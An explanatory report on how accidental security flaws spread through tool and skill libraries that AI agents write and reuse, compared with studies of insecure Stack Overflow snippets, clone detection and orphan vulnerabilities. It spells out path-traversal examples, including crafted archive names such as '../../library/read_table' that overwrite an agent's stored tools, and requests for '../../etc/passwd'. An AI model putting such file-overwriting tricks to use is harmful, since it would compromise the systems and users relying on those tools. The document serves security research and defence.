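# How insecure code spreads through tool libraries that AI agents write and reuse

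## How agents build tool libraries, and how a flaw can travel through one

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, taking actions such as running code, to complete a task. Some agents save small programs they write during one task and run them again in later tasks. A program that an agent can run by name is a tool, and the store it fetches tools from is a tool library. Many libraries also hold skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with code attached, that an agent loads when a task requires them.

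When an agent saves a program, it avoids solving the same problem twice, but it also saves any flaws in the program. A mistake in a throwaway script usually ends with the task, while one in a stored tool is still there the next time the tool is used, when other code may depend on it. Programmers already face this problem with code copied from websites and packages shared by thousands of projects. With agents, one model may write the code, judge whether it is worth keeping, and select it again months later, without any person having read it.

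### The loop, step by step

*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for an agent that starts with an empty library. Before question $t$, the library is $T_{t-1}$. The agent first finds and loads the stored tools relevant to the question. If something is missing, it writes new tools, $P_t$, as Python functions. It then works through the question by calling tools from both groups, and it can stop midway to write another if it finds a gap. Afterwards it revises the tools using the error reports from the run and adds the new ones to the library, so the next question starts from $T_t = T_{t-1} \cup P_t$.

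When the agent works on many questions in parallel, it tends to write the same tool several times. Li and colleagues therefore add a clean-up step, in which one model groups tools that do similar work and another writes a single replacement for each group.

The agent wrote only 97 tools over the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. When Li and colleagues reused this library on two other benchmarks, the agent needed no new tools. The tools it called most were general ones for searching the web, fetching the text of a page and evaluating mathematical expressions. Flawed code in such a tool would run repeatedly, in tasks very different from the one the tool was written for.

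### From Minecraft to everyday software

The idea goes back to *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. OpenAI's GPT-4 writes a program for each task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and Voyager stores the programs that work. A smaller model, GPT-3.5, describes each program, and Voyager indexes the program by an embedding of that description, a list of numbers representing its meaning. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a rough plan. Voyager turns the plan and the current state of the game into a query, retrieves the five programs whose descriptions are closest to the query, and adds them to GPT-4's prompt for writing the next program. The prompt also includes an instruction to make each function generic, because later functions will build on it.

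The search compares descriptions only. Two programs with the same description rank equally, even if one of them is unsafe.

The library helped. In a fresh world with an empty inventory, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe after an average of 19 rounds of prompting, compared with 36 without its library. Wang and colleagues also gave the library to their own version of AutoGPT, another agent program. Without it, AutoGPT failed all four unseen tasks on every attempt. With it, AutoGPT made the pickaxe once, a golden sword once and a compass twice, in three attempts at each. An agent can therefore benefit from stored code it didn't write, and can also pick up that code's flaws by reusing it.

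Other tool-making systems soon followed. In *CREATOR*, Qian, Han and colleagues (2023) split the work on mathematics and table problems into four stages: the model creates a tool, decides how to use it, runs it, and repairs it if the run fails. They stress that a tool made for one problem can be reused for similar ones. Alita, a general-purpose agent, builds tools from open-source code and packages them as servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. *Phronix* (2026), which identifies Alita as the system closest to its own design, stores what an agent learns from finished runs for use across tasks. It keeps code for the steps that are always the same and written skills for the parts that need judgement. Research of this kind has grown fast. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers on changing skill libraries and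 related work up to the end of May 2026, of which two dated from 2023 and 103 from 2026.

People can now install such agents on their own computers. One of them is Hermes, which stores each skill as a folder under `~/.hermes/skills/`, with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, according to Nous Research's *Skills System*. Hermes first gives the model a list of skill names, short descriptions and categories, about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) long. The model loads the full text of a skill only when it needs it, and supporting files after that. Hermes prompts the model to save a skill when it has worked out a procedure worth repeating, found a way past errors, or had its approach corrected by the user. By default, the model can create, patch and delete skills without anyone's approval, but a user can turn on a setting that holds every such change for review.

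### Accidental flaws, and an archive tool that has one

A flaw is a weakness in code, written by accident, that an attacker could exploit. The American non-profit MITRE hosts the standard catalogue of such weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *New to CWE* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability, and adds that developers often introduce weaknesses while building the product. A CWE number identifies a type of flaw. A specific vulnerability in a product gets a CVE number once it becomes public, as OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains.

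Suppose an agent needs to open a ZIP file, and writes this tool, shown in outline:

```
unpack_archive(archive, target_folder):
    for each file in archive:
        path = target_folder + "/" + file.name
        write file.contents to path
```

For a file called `report.csv` and the target folder `/work/inbox`, the tool correctly writes `/work/inbox/report.csv`. But whoever made the archive chose the file's name, and most operating systems treat `..` as "the folder above". An attacker can pack a file named `../../library/read_table`. The tool joins the folder and the name and writes to `/work/inbox/../../library/read_table`, which is the same as `/library/read_table`. If the agent keeps its tools in `/library`, the attacker has replaced one of them.

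This is path traversal, number 22 on the list. MITRE's *CWE-22* rates the likelihood of exploitation as high and lists overwriting programs or libraries as one way for an attacker to run code. The fix is a short check. Before writing anything, the tool works out where each path actually leads and refuses any that ends outside the target folder.

OpenClaw, a personal agent program, had this flaw in early 2026. According to VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-28486* (2026), a crafted archive could write files outside the intended folder when a user ran the install commands for skills, plugins and other add-ons. VulnCheck rated the flaw medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10, and version 2026.2.14 fixed it. A second record, in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), describes the same type of flaw in OpenClaw's handling of TAR files, another archive format. The same version fixed that flaw.

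Malicious code can move through a library in the same ways as insecure code, but its author intends the harm, and the code does it when it runs. `unpack_archive` contains no hostile instruction and was written without harmful intent. It works as intended, possibly for years, until someone sends an archive that triggers the flaw, so it is harder to spot by looking for suspicious behaviour. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about deliberate attacks, but two of its observations also apply to accidental flaws: a tool that an agent wrote for itself has no outside audit trail, and a dangerous tool that proves useful tends to be kept.

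### Call, copying and imitation

Some weeks later, the agent has to download datasets, many of which arrive as archives, so it writes a new tool, `fetch_dataset`. The old flaw can end up in the new tool in three ways.

In reuse by call, `fetch_dataset` downloads the file and then runs `unpack_archive` to unpack it, so there is still only one faulty piece of code. Repairing it makes `fetch_dataset` safe from its next run, along with every other tool that calls the repaired version. Until then, the flaw can become more dangerous even if no one changes `unpack_archive`. OpenClaw's own advisory, which GCVE reproduces as *GHSA-V892-HWPG-JWQP* (2026), limits the problem to users who install from an untrusted archive. If the agent first wrote `unpack_archive` to unpack its own backups, the flaw posed little risk, but the risk grows once `fetch_dataset` passes it files from the web, because strangers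 choose the file names in those archives.

The agent can copy the flaw by pasting the loop from `unpack_archive` into `fetch_dataset`. Fixing the original doesn't fix the copy, so someone has to find and fix each copy separately. Copies are easy to search for as long as nobody has renamed the variables or changed the formatting.

A flaw is harder to trace when it spreads by imitation. The model reads `unpack_archive` as an example and writes its own tool, say `restore_snapshot`, which handles TAR files, uses other names and has a progress bar. The new tool still joins the folder and the file name without checking where the resulting path leads. Voyager's design encourages this, since it shows the model the five retrieved programs so that the model can learn from them. Repairing `unpack_archive` doesn't fix `restore_snapshot`, and a search for the original code may well miss the new tool.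 The repair might still help later, because the next tool written from that example would have a safe pattern to follow.

In the Yunjue agent's clean-up step, a model reads several similar tools and writes one to replace them, which then serves every later task. If one of the originals checked its file names and another did not, the replacement will have the check only if the model carries it over. Li and colleagues say the merge is meant to combine capabilities and remove redundancy, and neither aim favours the version with the check.

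An agent can write two similar tools independently. Li and colleagues ran their agent on one benchmark twice, once from an empty library and once from the library it had built on Humanity's Last Exam, and compared the tools that each run had added. The two sets overlapped in function by 71%, and some tools matched exactly, though neither run had copied the other. The same model had written much the same code for the same work, and it could repeat a flaw in the same way. Anyone who finds `restore_snapshot` next to `unpack_archive` therefore can't tell from the resemblance alone whether the first came from the second.

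### Private, shared and public libraries

How far a flaw spreads also depends on who reads from the library. Hermes supports all three arrangements, but its library is private by default. The skills are stored in one user's profile, so a flaw in them can reach only the later work of that user's agent and anything that agent passes on.

A user can also point several agents at one folder, or tell Hermes to write new skills to a shared location. If one agent stores a flawed skill there, the others can load it immediately. Repairs are also available immediately, because Hermes patches a shared skill in place if it has permission to write to the folder. But if an agent has a private skill with the same name as a shared one, Hermes loads the private skill and hides the shared one, so an agent with an old, flawed copy under that name would keep using it after the shared version was fixed. Sharing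 can also extend beyond one team, as in SkillClaw, a system mentioned in Li's survey that uses the interactions of many OpenClaw users to revise the skills they share.

A registry is a public site where people publish packages, tools or skills for others to install. Nous Research's Hermes can search and install skills from several registries, including skills.sh and ClawHub. Installing a skill puts a copy on the user's disk, so after the publisher fixes a flaw, each user still has to run an update. To avoid overwriting local changes, the update command skips any skill whose files no longer match what the user installed. Hermes lets its agent edit any skill, so even a small improvement by the agent stops an installed skill from getting later security fixes unless the user forces the update.

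### Why a tool that works can still be unsafe

Most of these systems check a tool before keeping it. In Voyager, a second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the program has achieved the task, and if it has, the program goes into the library. In CREATOR, the model repairs a tool when running it produces an error. Li and colleagues note that "a program either succeeds or throws an exception", and their agent uses that signal without human help. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) prompts its tool-writing model to put functional correctness and robustness ahead of premature generalisation. Among the systems in Li's survey, the usual checks are unit tests, trial runs, rewards from the environment and scoring by another model. All of these checks mainly test whether the tool does its job.

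`unpack_archive` gives the same result as a safe version on every archive whose file names stay inside the target folder, so tests that use only such archives can't reveal the flaw. Ordinary use is also unlikely to reveal it. If, for example, one archive in 100,000 were hostile, the probability of encountering at least one in a hundred runs would be $1-(1-0.00001)^{100}$, or about 0.1%. Even then, the run would probably look like a success, because the tool would write all the files and finish without an error.

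The safe version might even look worse. It rejects a hostile archive and reports an error, which a system that learns from exceptions could treat as a defect to fix. I would not expect this often, because such archives are rare, but it means the feedback favors the unsafe version in the case where the difference matters.

 

A test can expose the flaw if it includes a hostile archive, but some hostile archives won't reveal it. MITRE describes a program that removes `../` from the names it receives as a safeguard, but removes only the first one in each name. A test using `../secret` would pass because the program handles that name safely. But `../../../etc/passwd` would become `../../etc/passwd`, which still leads two directories up.

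## Measurements of insecure code copied from Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask and answer questions. Answers often include a few lines of code, called a snippet, that readers can paste into their own programs. Readers can also vote on posts, comment on them and edit the code, but a correction on the website doesn't reach programs that already contain the snippet. Researchers can download the site's contents, including old versions of each post, and search other software for the same code.

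### Insecure snippets in Android apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) ran such a search on Android apps. They took all Android posts up to March 2016, about 820,000 questions and 1.2 million answers, and kept only the snippets that call a security library, for example to encrypt data or open a protected connection. That left 4,019 snippets, 3,834 of them distinct.

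Two reviewers read the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers and labelled each one secure or insecure, and a third settled disagreements. They used "insecure" only for obvious weaknesses, such as an outdated cipher, an encryption key written into the program, or a connection that doesn't check the server's identity. They labelled code secure if it broke with good practice but offered no easy attack, or if its safety depended on a value the developer still had to supply. The reviewers labelled 420 snippets insecure. Fischer and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels, using only the words and symbols in the code, and applied it to the whole set, which gave 1,161 insecure snippets. In the best of five test rounds, the classifier's labels matched the reviewers' on 90% of snippets, but it missed 19 of the 84 insecure ones.

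Google Play distributes apps in compiled form, so the researchers couldn't compare the text of apps and snippets. They translated both into a common format and compared their operations and how data flowed between those operations. This method still finds a snippet after small edits. A match also required the same constants and the same calls to security libraries. About a third of the question snippets and 15% of the answer snippets were too broken to translate.

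Of the 1,305,820 free Android apps in the study, 15.4% contained a security-related snippet from Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. The second figure counts apps, not snippets, and one snippet, found in 180,388 apps, accounts for most of them. An Android app uses a component called a TrustManager to check a server's certificate, the file that proves the server's identity. The snippet leaves this component's methods empty, so the app accepts any certificate, and an attacker between the phone and the server can pose as the server. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of those studied. One of these, in 18,000 apps, used the AES cipher in a mode that turns identical blocks of data into identical encrypted blocks.

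The most common snippet is the weakest evidence of copying. Its methods contain no code to compare, so Fischer and colleagues matched it by the names of three methods. Java requires those names in any component of this kind, so a programmer who leaves the methods empty will produce a match even without having seen Stack Overflow. All 180,388 apps have the flaw, but nobody knows how many copied it from Stack Overflow. The 3.4% is a more reliable measure of copying.

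Insecure snippets spread even when comments warned about them, and those with warnings appeared in more apps than those without. The TrustManager snippet had such warnings. The most copied quarter of insecure answer snippets averaged 11,915 views, compared with 7,805 for the least copied quarter. Popular posts probably attract both copies and comments, and someone in a hurry may copy the code without reading the comments below it.

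### C++ snippets in GitHub projects

Some open-source code on the hosting site GitHub includes links to the Stack Overflow answers its programmers used. Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, followed these links and collected 72,483 C++ snippets from 1,325 answers. Most were exact duplicates because the archive they used stores a post's code again whenever someone edits the post. Removing the duplicates left 2,056 snippets to read.

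Three reviewers with training in secure coding flagged 498 suspect snippets. In a second round, they also read the question, the comments and the later edits, which left 99 flawed snippets in 69 answers. The work took 868 hours. Before discussion, the reviewers' agreement was only 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a larger group settled the cases by majority vote. Different reviewers might well have chosen a somewhat different set of snippets.

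The flaws belonged to 31 CWE types. The most frequent were bad coding practices (CWE-1006), failure to check for unusual conditions (CWE-754) and improper input validation (CWE-20). CWE-1006 covers careless habits that an attacker can't necessarily exploit. CWE-20 covers trusting an input without checking it, which is also the basic mistake in path traversal, though path traversal isn't among the 31 types.

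One flawed snippet came from an accepted answer with more than 174,000 views. It builds a random string by drawing characters from a list of 63 entries. The last entry is the null character, which marks the end of a string in C++, so the string ends early whenever the program draws it. A programmer who tries the code a few times may see nothing wrong.

According to the paper's abstract, 2,859 GitHub projects reused the flawed snippets. The results show that this figure counts links from GitHub files to the 69 answers, and a programmer can link to an answer without copying the flawed part. Verdi and colleagues therefore searched the linked files for distinctive sequences of words from each snippet, a method that was correct for 79% of a test sample. The search picked out 287 files, and when the researchers read them, they found a corrected version in 34 and the flaw in 253. The count of 253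 is better supported, though it leaves out every copy made without a link to the answer.

Verdi and colleagues then sent 174 reports to the projects, each with an attack scenario and a suggested fix. They received 15 replies. None disputed the flaw, but only two maintainers said they had fixed it, and eight kept the code because they said it would never be exposed online.

Those eight may have been right, just as `unpack_archive` posed little risk while it opened only the agent's own backups. But their judgement applies only to the present use. Verdi and colleagues call it a dangerous assumption because someone could later reuse the component elsewhere without knowing why the maintainer thought it safe.

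### Fixes that never reached the copies

Answers also change after people copy them. Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software*, compared all versions of 1.5 million edited snippets with the code of 11,479 popular GitHub projects. Using clone detection, which searches for identical or nearly identical code, they found reused snippets in 2,824 projects, 2,109 of which had at least one outdated version. They found no sign in the projects' histories that anyone had ever updated a copied snippet to match a newer version.

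Most of the missed edits were unrelated to security. Jallow and colleagues checked them by hand and confirmed 26 posts with fixes for bugs or vulnerabilities that were missing from 43 projects. In January 2012, developers of one of these projects, the widely used search engine Apache Lucene-Solr, added a snippet that let a crafted XML file expose confidential data. Someone corrected the snippet on Stack Overflow in March 2021, but the project still had the old code.

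The 43 projects are probably a lower bound, because the method detects a flaw only if somebody pointed it out on Stack Overflow. Other programmers had also forked each affected project (copied it as a whole) 1,085 times on average.

Jallow and colleagues could reconstruct the order of events in 29 cases. In 17 of them, the project copied the snippet before anyone commented on the problem, and the comment came an average of 1,060 days later. In the other 12, the warning had been on the page for more than a year on average when the project copied the snippet. A tool that warns people while they copy could have helped only in those 12 cases. In the other 17, the programmer would have needed a message years afterwards.

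Jallow and colleagues notified all 43 projects, and 33 provided a fix. Three others were no longer maintained and seven didn't answer. Verdi and colleagues obtained only two fixes, but the results aren't directly comparable because Jallow and colleagues had chosen popular, active projects and emailed the main contributor when a project had no policy for reporting security problems, while Verdi and colleagues used a script that filed reports automatically. Still, the 33 fixes suggest that many maintainers had left the flaw in place because they didn't know about it. In an interview reported by the science news service idw, Jallow advised developers to "find a way to remember" the snippets they use, since no automated tool yet told them about updates.

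### Which findings held on newer data

If snippets keep changing, measurements of them may go out of date too. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier studies with newer copies of the site. The results changed for four: Zhang and colleagues' study of C and C++ snippets, Hong and colleagues' tool for detecting insecure posts, Rahman and colleagues' study of Python, and Campos and colleagues' study of JavaScript.

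| What the study measured | Original result | Newer result |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ snippets with a weakness | 11,748 | 30,254 |
| Weak C and C++ snippets that improved after three or more edits | 41.8% | 7.4% |
| Posts flagged by the detection tool that were truly insecure | 91% | 11% |
| Python questions with at least one insecure answer | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Average rule violations per JavaScript snippet, mostly of style | 11.9 | 28.8 |

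The C and C++ figures got worse, but the Python figures got better. Some of the differences come from the methods. For C and C++, Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the scanning program and had to replace the step that recognises the language. When they ran the detection tool on the same edition of the data that Hong and colleagues had used, it flagged 26,550 posts instead of the 12,458 originally reported, so newer posts alone can't explain its poor score.

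In both rounds, about 93% of the weak C and C++ snippets had their weakness from the first version. The share of weak snippets that nobody had revised rose from 69% to 81%. These two results matter more for the spread of flaws than the totals do. For Python, Jallow and Bugiel again found no significant difference in reputation between users who posted insecure code and those who didn't.

Fischer and colleagues wrote the other two studies, and their labels proved stable. Jallow and Bugiel located 2,370 of the 4,019 snippets from the 2017 study, including 687 labeled "insecure". By September 2023, more than seven years after the original data collection, edits had made only nine of those 687 secure. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few readers know enough cryptography to spot and correct such mistakes. They also disagreed with the original expert label in six of the posts they checked.

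Jallow and Bugiel tested only the labels. They couldn't repeat the search of Android apps because the original classifier was unavailable and other parts of the software no longer worked, and they didn't repeat the review by Verdi and colleagues. The 15.4% of apps and the 253 files therefore describe software from when the original studies were done, and today's figures could be higher or lower.

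### Did the website cause the flaws?

A match shows that the same code is on Stack Overflow and in an app, but not which came first. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that a third source could have supplied both. Their results give some reason to worry about this, because 198,347 of the 200,672 apps with a match matched a snippet from a question, while 40,786 matched one from an answer. People who ask a question often paste in code they already have, which may come from a tutorial or an app.

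Fischer and colleagues reply that Stack Overflow is the most popular site of its kind and that snippets with more views turned up in more apps. Both facts are consistent with copying, but a post about a common programming task would also attract many readers, and many people would write similar code for that task on their own. Jallow and colleagues partly addressed this problem by excluding every snippet that appeared on Stack Overflow only after it had appeared in the project. The remaining snippets can't have been copied from the project to Stack Overflow, but both could have copied from a third source.

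Proof that a programmer copied code from Stack Overflow doesn't show whether they would have written something safer without it. An experiment can test this, such as the one Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe, which they first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking For*. They limited Android developers to different sources of information and had them write code for common security tasks. According to Jallow and colleagues' summary, the 54 participants were more likely to write secure code if they worked from books or official documentation. Those who used Stack Overflow wrote code that was more often insecure but also more often worked as intended.

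In this experiment, the researchers decided who used which source, so the result can't be explained just by careless programmers preferring Stack Overflow. It therefore provides causal evidence, which the searches of apps and projects don't. But the participants were a small group doing set tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same thing happens in ordinary work. It also compared whole sources, so it doesn't show that any particular snippet caused a flaw in any particular app.

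### What helped the flaws to spread

The Stack Overflow answers in the C++ study averaged more than 95,000 views each, so one mistake could reach many programmers. An agent's library is much smaller, but the agent searches it automatically before writing anything new. The Yunjue agent's heavy use of a few general tools suggests that reuse in such libraries could be just as concentrated.

Participants in Acar and colleagues' study who used Stack Overflow wrote more working programs but also more insecure ones, so a reader who judges a snippet by running it will often accept a flawed one because it does what they wanted. Voyager and similar agents use much the same test to decide what code to store.

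Finally, nobody told the people who had copied a snippet when it changed. The corrections were public, and most maintainers in Jallow and colleagues' study acted once they heard about them, but Stack Overflow had no record of who had copied the code. An agent that pastes part of one tool into another creates the same problem unless its library records the copy.

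## Clone detection and flaws that survive in unpatched copies

Without a record of who copied a piece of code, anyone who wants to repair the copies has to search for clones, which are pieces of identical or very similar code, whether or not one was copied from another. Some clone detectors look only for clones of code with a known flaw. How many they find depends mainly on how much the copies differ from the original.

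### Four types of clone

Take the loop from `unpack_archive` as the original:

```
for file in archive:
    path = target_folder + "/" + file.name
    write file.contents to path
```

A Type 1 clone is an exact copy, apart from spacing and comments:

```
for file in archive:
    # work out where the file goes
    path = target_folder + "/" + file.name
    write file.contents to path
```

In a Type 2 clone, the names have changed but the structure hasn't:

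```
for item in bundle:
    dest = out_dir + "/" + item.name
    write item.contents to dest
```

A Type 3 clone has statements added, removed or changed. This one reports its progress:

```
for file in archive:
    path = target_folder + "/" + file.name
    show_progress(file.name)
    write file.contents to path
```

A Type 4 clone does the same job with different code:

```
names = list_names(bundle)
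while names is not empty:
    name = take_first(names)
    save(read(bundle, name), join(out_dir, name))
```

These definitions follow *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), which also applies them to language models. A model that reproduces its training data word for word produces a Type 1 clone, and one that replaces the names in that code with the user's produces a Type 2 clone.

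None of the five loops checks where the path leads, so all of them have the flaw. But a repaired version looks much the same:

```
for file in archive:
    path = target_folder + "/" + file.name
    if path leads outside target_folder: stop
    write file.contents to path
```

The repair adds one statement, so the safe loop is a Type 3 clone of the unsafe one. A detector that allows for added statements can find the unsafe copy that includes a progress report, but it may also flag the repaired loop by mistake. A stricter detector avoids that false alarm but misses the unsafe copy.

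### VUDDY: comparing whole functions

*VUDDY* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2017) takes the strict approach. It splits a C or C++ program into functions and, in each one, replaces the parameters, local variables, data types and names of called functions with standard placeholders. It then deletes spaces and comments and puts everything in lower case. For example, the body of a function that adds two numbers, `return a + b;`, becomes `returnfparam+fparam;`, even if somebody renames `a` and `b`.

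VUDDY stores the length of this text, here 20 characters, with a hash, a short code computed from the text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never do. Kim and colleagues did this for 5,664 functions with known flaws, taking each one from a project's history as it stood just before a security fix. To check a new program, VUDDY compares the hashes of its functions with those of flawed functions of the same length. It skips functions shorter than 50 characters because short functions often match by chance.

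VUDDY found 166 flawed functions in an Android phone's software by exact matching, and 206 when it also replaced the names. Kim and colleagues checked the results by hand and found no false alarms. VUDDY also found an old flaw in Linux. Developers had fixed it in the ext2 file system in 2008, but eight years later it was still in another file system, nilfs2. The nilfs2 code was very similar but called `nilfs_get_page` where ext2 called `ext2_get_page`.

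VUDDY detects Type 1 and Type 2 clones but misses Types 3 and 4, because adding a single statement changes the hash. Kim and colleagues accepted this limit because small differences can decide whether code is safe. For example, Linux developers once fixed a flaw just by reordering some statements. On the Apache web server, VUDDY reported nine flawed functions, all correctly, and missed two that other detectors found. SourcererCC, which tolerates more differences between copies, reported 56, but 54 were false alarms, mostly repaired functions that it had matched to the flawed versions.

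### MOVERY: looking for the flaw and the fix

To tolerate edits without confusing flawed and repaired code, *MOVERY* (Woo, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the oldest flawed version of each function, the last flawed version and the repaired one. It lists the lines that the repair deleted, the lines connected to them and the conditions that lead to them. It keeps only lines that both flawed versions share, so later edits to the rest of the function don't matter. It makes a second list of the lines that the repair added and the lines connected to those.

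MOVERY reports a function if it contains every line on the first list and none on the second, and if it also resembles one of the flawed versions. To measure resemblance, it treats the two functions as sets of lines, $f$ and $g$, and requires

$$\frac{|f \cap g|}{|f \cup g|} \geq 0.5,$$

which means that they share at least half of all the different lines they contain.

The repair of `unpack_archive` only adds a check. For repairs that delete nothing, MOVERY uses only the list of added lines and the resemblance test. The copy with the progress report scores 0.75 because it shares three of four lines with the original, and it lacks the check, so this rule would report it. The repaired loop also scores 0.75, but it contains the check, so the rule would pass it. If a programmer made another copy safe in a different way, such as by rejecting every name that contains `..`, the rule could report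 it by mistake because it looks for the lines of one particular repair.

Woo and colleagues tested MOVERY on ten popular C and C++ programs. It found 415 flawed clones, compared with 72 for VUDDY, and 96% of its reports were correct. The text of 91% of the clones differed from the published flawed version, which explains why VUDDY missed so many. The comparison favours MOVERY somewhat, because Woo and colleagues chose only programs in which it had found at least one flawed clone.

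MOVERY still misses Type 4 clones, such as a `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop, and Type 3 clones with too many changes. It also searches only the parts of a program that seem to come from the original project, which it identifies by looking for at least one identical function. If a model had read `unpack_archive` and written `restore_snapshot` in its own way, there might be no identical function, and MOVERY would never examine the new tool.

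### Newer detectors and code written by models

Since then, researchers have tried to loosen the search further and remove the false alarms afterwards. *VulCoCo* (2025) retrieves similar functions by comparing embeddings, as Voyager does with its descriptions, and then uses a language model to check whether each function still has the flaw. It found a flawed clone in the program radare2 that older tools had missed because names and formatting had changed. *Similar but Patched Code Considered Harmful* (2024) describes a filter that works with many existing detectors and uses the code's change history to recognise functions that already have the fix.

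Flaws that recur in different code remain hard to find. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) tested two detectors on vulnerabilities that developers had fixed in one place but not in another. One detector, FIRE, caught only 52% of the unfixed flaws, compared with its usual 90%, possibly because the flawed places differed too much from each other.

This matters for agents because language models rarely repeat code exactly. According to *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026), they tend to produce Type 4 clones, which existing tools detect poorly in code that agents submit to projects. A search that finds no clones is therefore weak evidence that none exist. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) found no clones between projects in code that models probably wrote, and suggests this is because the projects used different programming languages. In an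 agent's library, one model usually writes all the tools, often in one language, so more of them may be similar.

### Orphan vulnerabilities

Even exact copies can stay flawed for years. *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2022) examines orphan vulnerabilities, which are flaws that developers fixed in the original project but that remained in copies elsewhere.

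One study used World of Code, an archive of nearly all public open-source code. For each flaw, the study's tool started from the change that fixed it and collected the earlier, flawed versions of the file and the later, repaired ones. It then searched the archive for every project that had ever contained a flawed version and checked which version each project had now. The tool compared hashes of whole files, so it found only exact copies. If a project had changed the file in its own way, the tool recorded the result as unknown.

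Reid and colleagues studied four flaws in this way. Three of them were in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet connections, and libpng, which reads images:

| Flaw | Year of the original fix | Projects still flawed in 2021 | Projects with the fix | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, in OpenSSL | 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 |
| CVE-2017-12652, in libpng | 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 |
| CVE-2021-3449, in OpenSSL | 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 |

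The publicity around Heartbleed may have reached many maintainers. Of the 121 projects that still had the flaw, 113 had been inactive since before the fix. The libpng flaw got much less attention, and tens of thousands of projects still had it more than three years later. That count includes many forks and abandoned projects, and perhaps some versions of the file from before the flaw existed. But when Reid and colleagues picked 88 active, independent projects and read the code, they confirmed the flaw in 82. The other six had repaired or removed the file since the archive's last update.

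GitHub's automatic warning service, Dependabot, didn't report the libpng flaw in any of these projects because it relies on the list of packages that a project declares, and a pasted file isn't on that list. Reid and colleagues sent a patch to all 82 projects and waited up to two weeks. Seven accepted it, one installed a newer libpng, two chose to keep the flawed code, and the rest didn't answer.

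In a later, larger study, *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain*, Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) began with 3,615 flawed files from public vulnerability records. They found about 3.04 million flawed copies of 3,014 of these files in 719,131 other projects. Only 3.3% of the copies had later received the fixed version. Another 2.3% had changed in some other way, and 94.4% had never changed.

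Most of these projects were small, with a median of seven recorded changes, and many were probably never in serious use. A flawed file also does no harm if the program never runs the flawed part. But even in popular projects, those with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), half of the flaws lasted more than three years. As with the Stack Overflow snippets, many maintainers acted once somebody told them. When the researchers wrote to popular projects that had published a security contact, two-thirds replied, and half had fixed the flaw a month later.

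*File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 cases of copying. Only 4.3% recorded where the file came from, and 2.0% recorded a version that someone could check. The paper reports that between 47% and 84% of copies with known vulnerabilities adopted the original project's fix, compared with 3.3% in the 2023 study. The two studies selected their copies differently, so neither figure gives a general repair rate.

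All three studies count only copies of whole files, so they would miss a loop that an agent pasted from `unpack_archive` into another tool.

### One path traversal flaw in 1,756 projects

Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, and their co-author Gadyatskaya followed a single insecure snippet across GitHub. It is a small web server for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser:

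```
for each request:
    path = join(current_folder, request.path)
    send the contents of path
```

This is the same mistake as in `unpack_archive`, except that the attacker reads files instead of writing them, for example by requesting `../../etc/passwd`. Some versions load the whole file into memory before sending it, so an attacker can also crash the server by requesting a very large file.

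Projects use different variable names, so Akhoundali and colleagues searched for words likely to stay the same, such as the names of library functions. They found 40,546 projects. Semgrep, a program for static analysis (checking code without running it), flagged 8,397 files as vulnerable. The researchers tried to run each file in an isolated container and got 4,489 ready for an attack. To test whether each flaw was real, they placed a file with random contents outside the shared folder, requested it in various ways, and checked whether the server sent it back.

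The attack worked on 1,756 projects, with a median severity of 9.1 out of 10. The true number is higher, because the search missed some projects and many others failed to start. The researchers manually ran the 30 most popular projects that didn't start automatically and found nine more vulnerable ones. Unlike a clone detector, this final test doesn't depend on code similarity. It would catch a completely rewritten server as long as the earlier steps selected it, but every new kind of flaw needs its own attack.

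When the researchers simply told chatbots to fix the flaw, the results varied widely, and some patches introduced new vulnerabilities. They therefore designed the repair themselves, a check that rejects any request containing two dots in a row, and had GPT-4 write it into each project's code. They then tested that the server still worked and that the attack failed, and ended up with 1,600 valid patches.

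Getting maintainers to apply the patches was harder. Akhoundali and colleagues sent full details to 464 projects, and 63 (14%) fixed the flaw. Of 31 very popular projects they contacted privately, 13 fixed it. Some of the others said they used the server only for development or testing, and two mistook the report for spam. The researchers didn't contact most of the unpopular or abandoned projects, so the 14% applies only to projects that were notified.

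### Why the snippet looked safe for years

The oldest copy the researchers found was a Gist, a snippet shared through GitHub, from 2010. In 2012 a developer commented that it was vulnerable. Another repeated the warning in 2014, but someone else tested the code and declared it safe. The same argument happened again in 2018.

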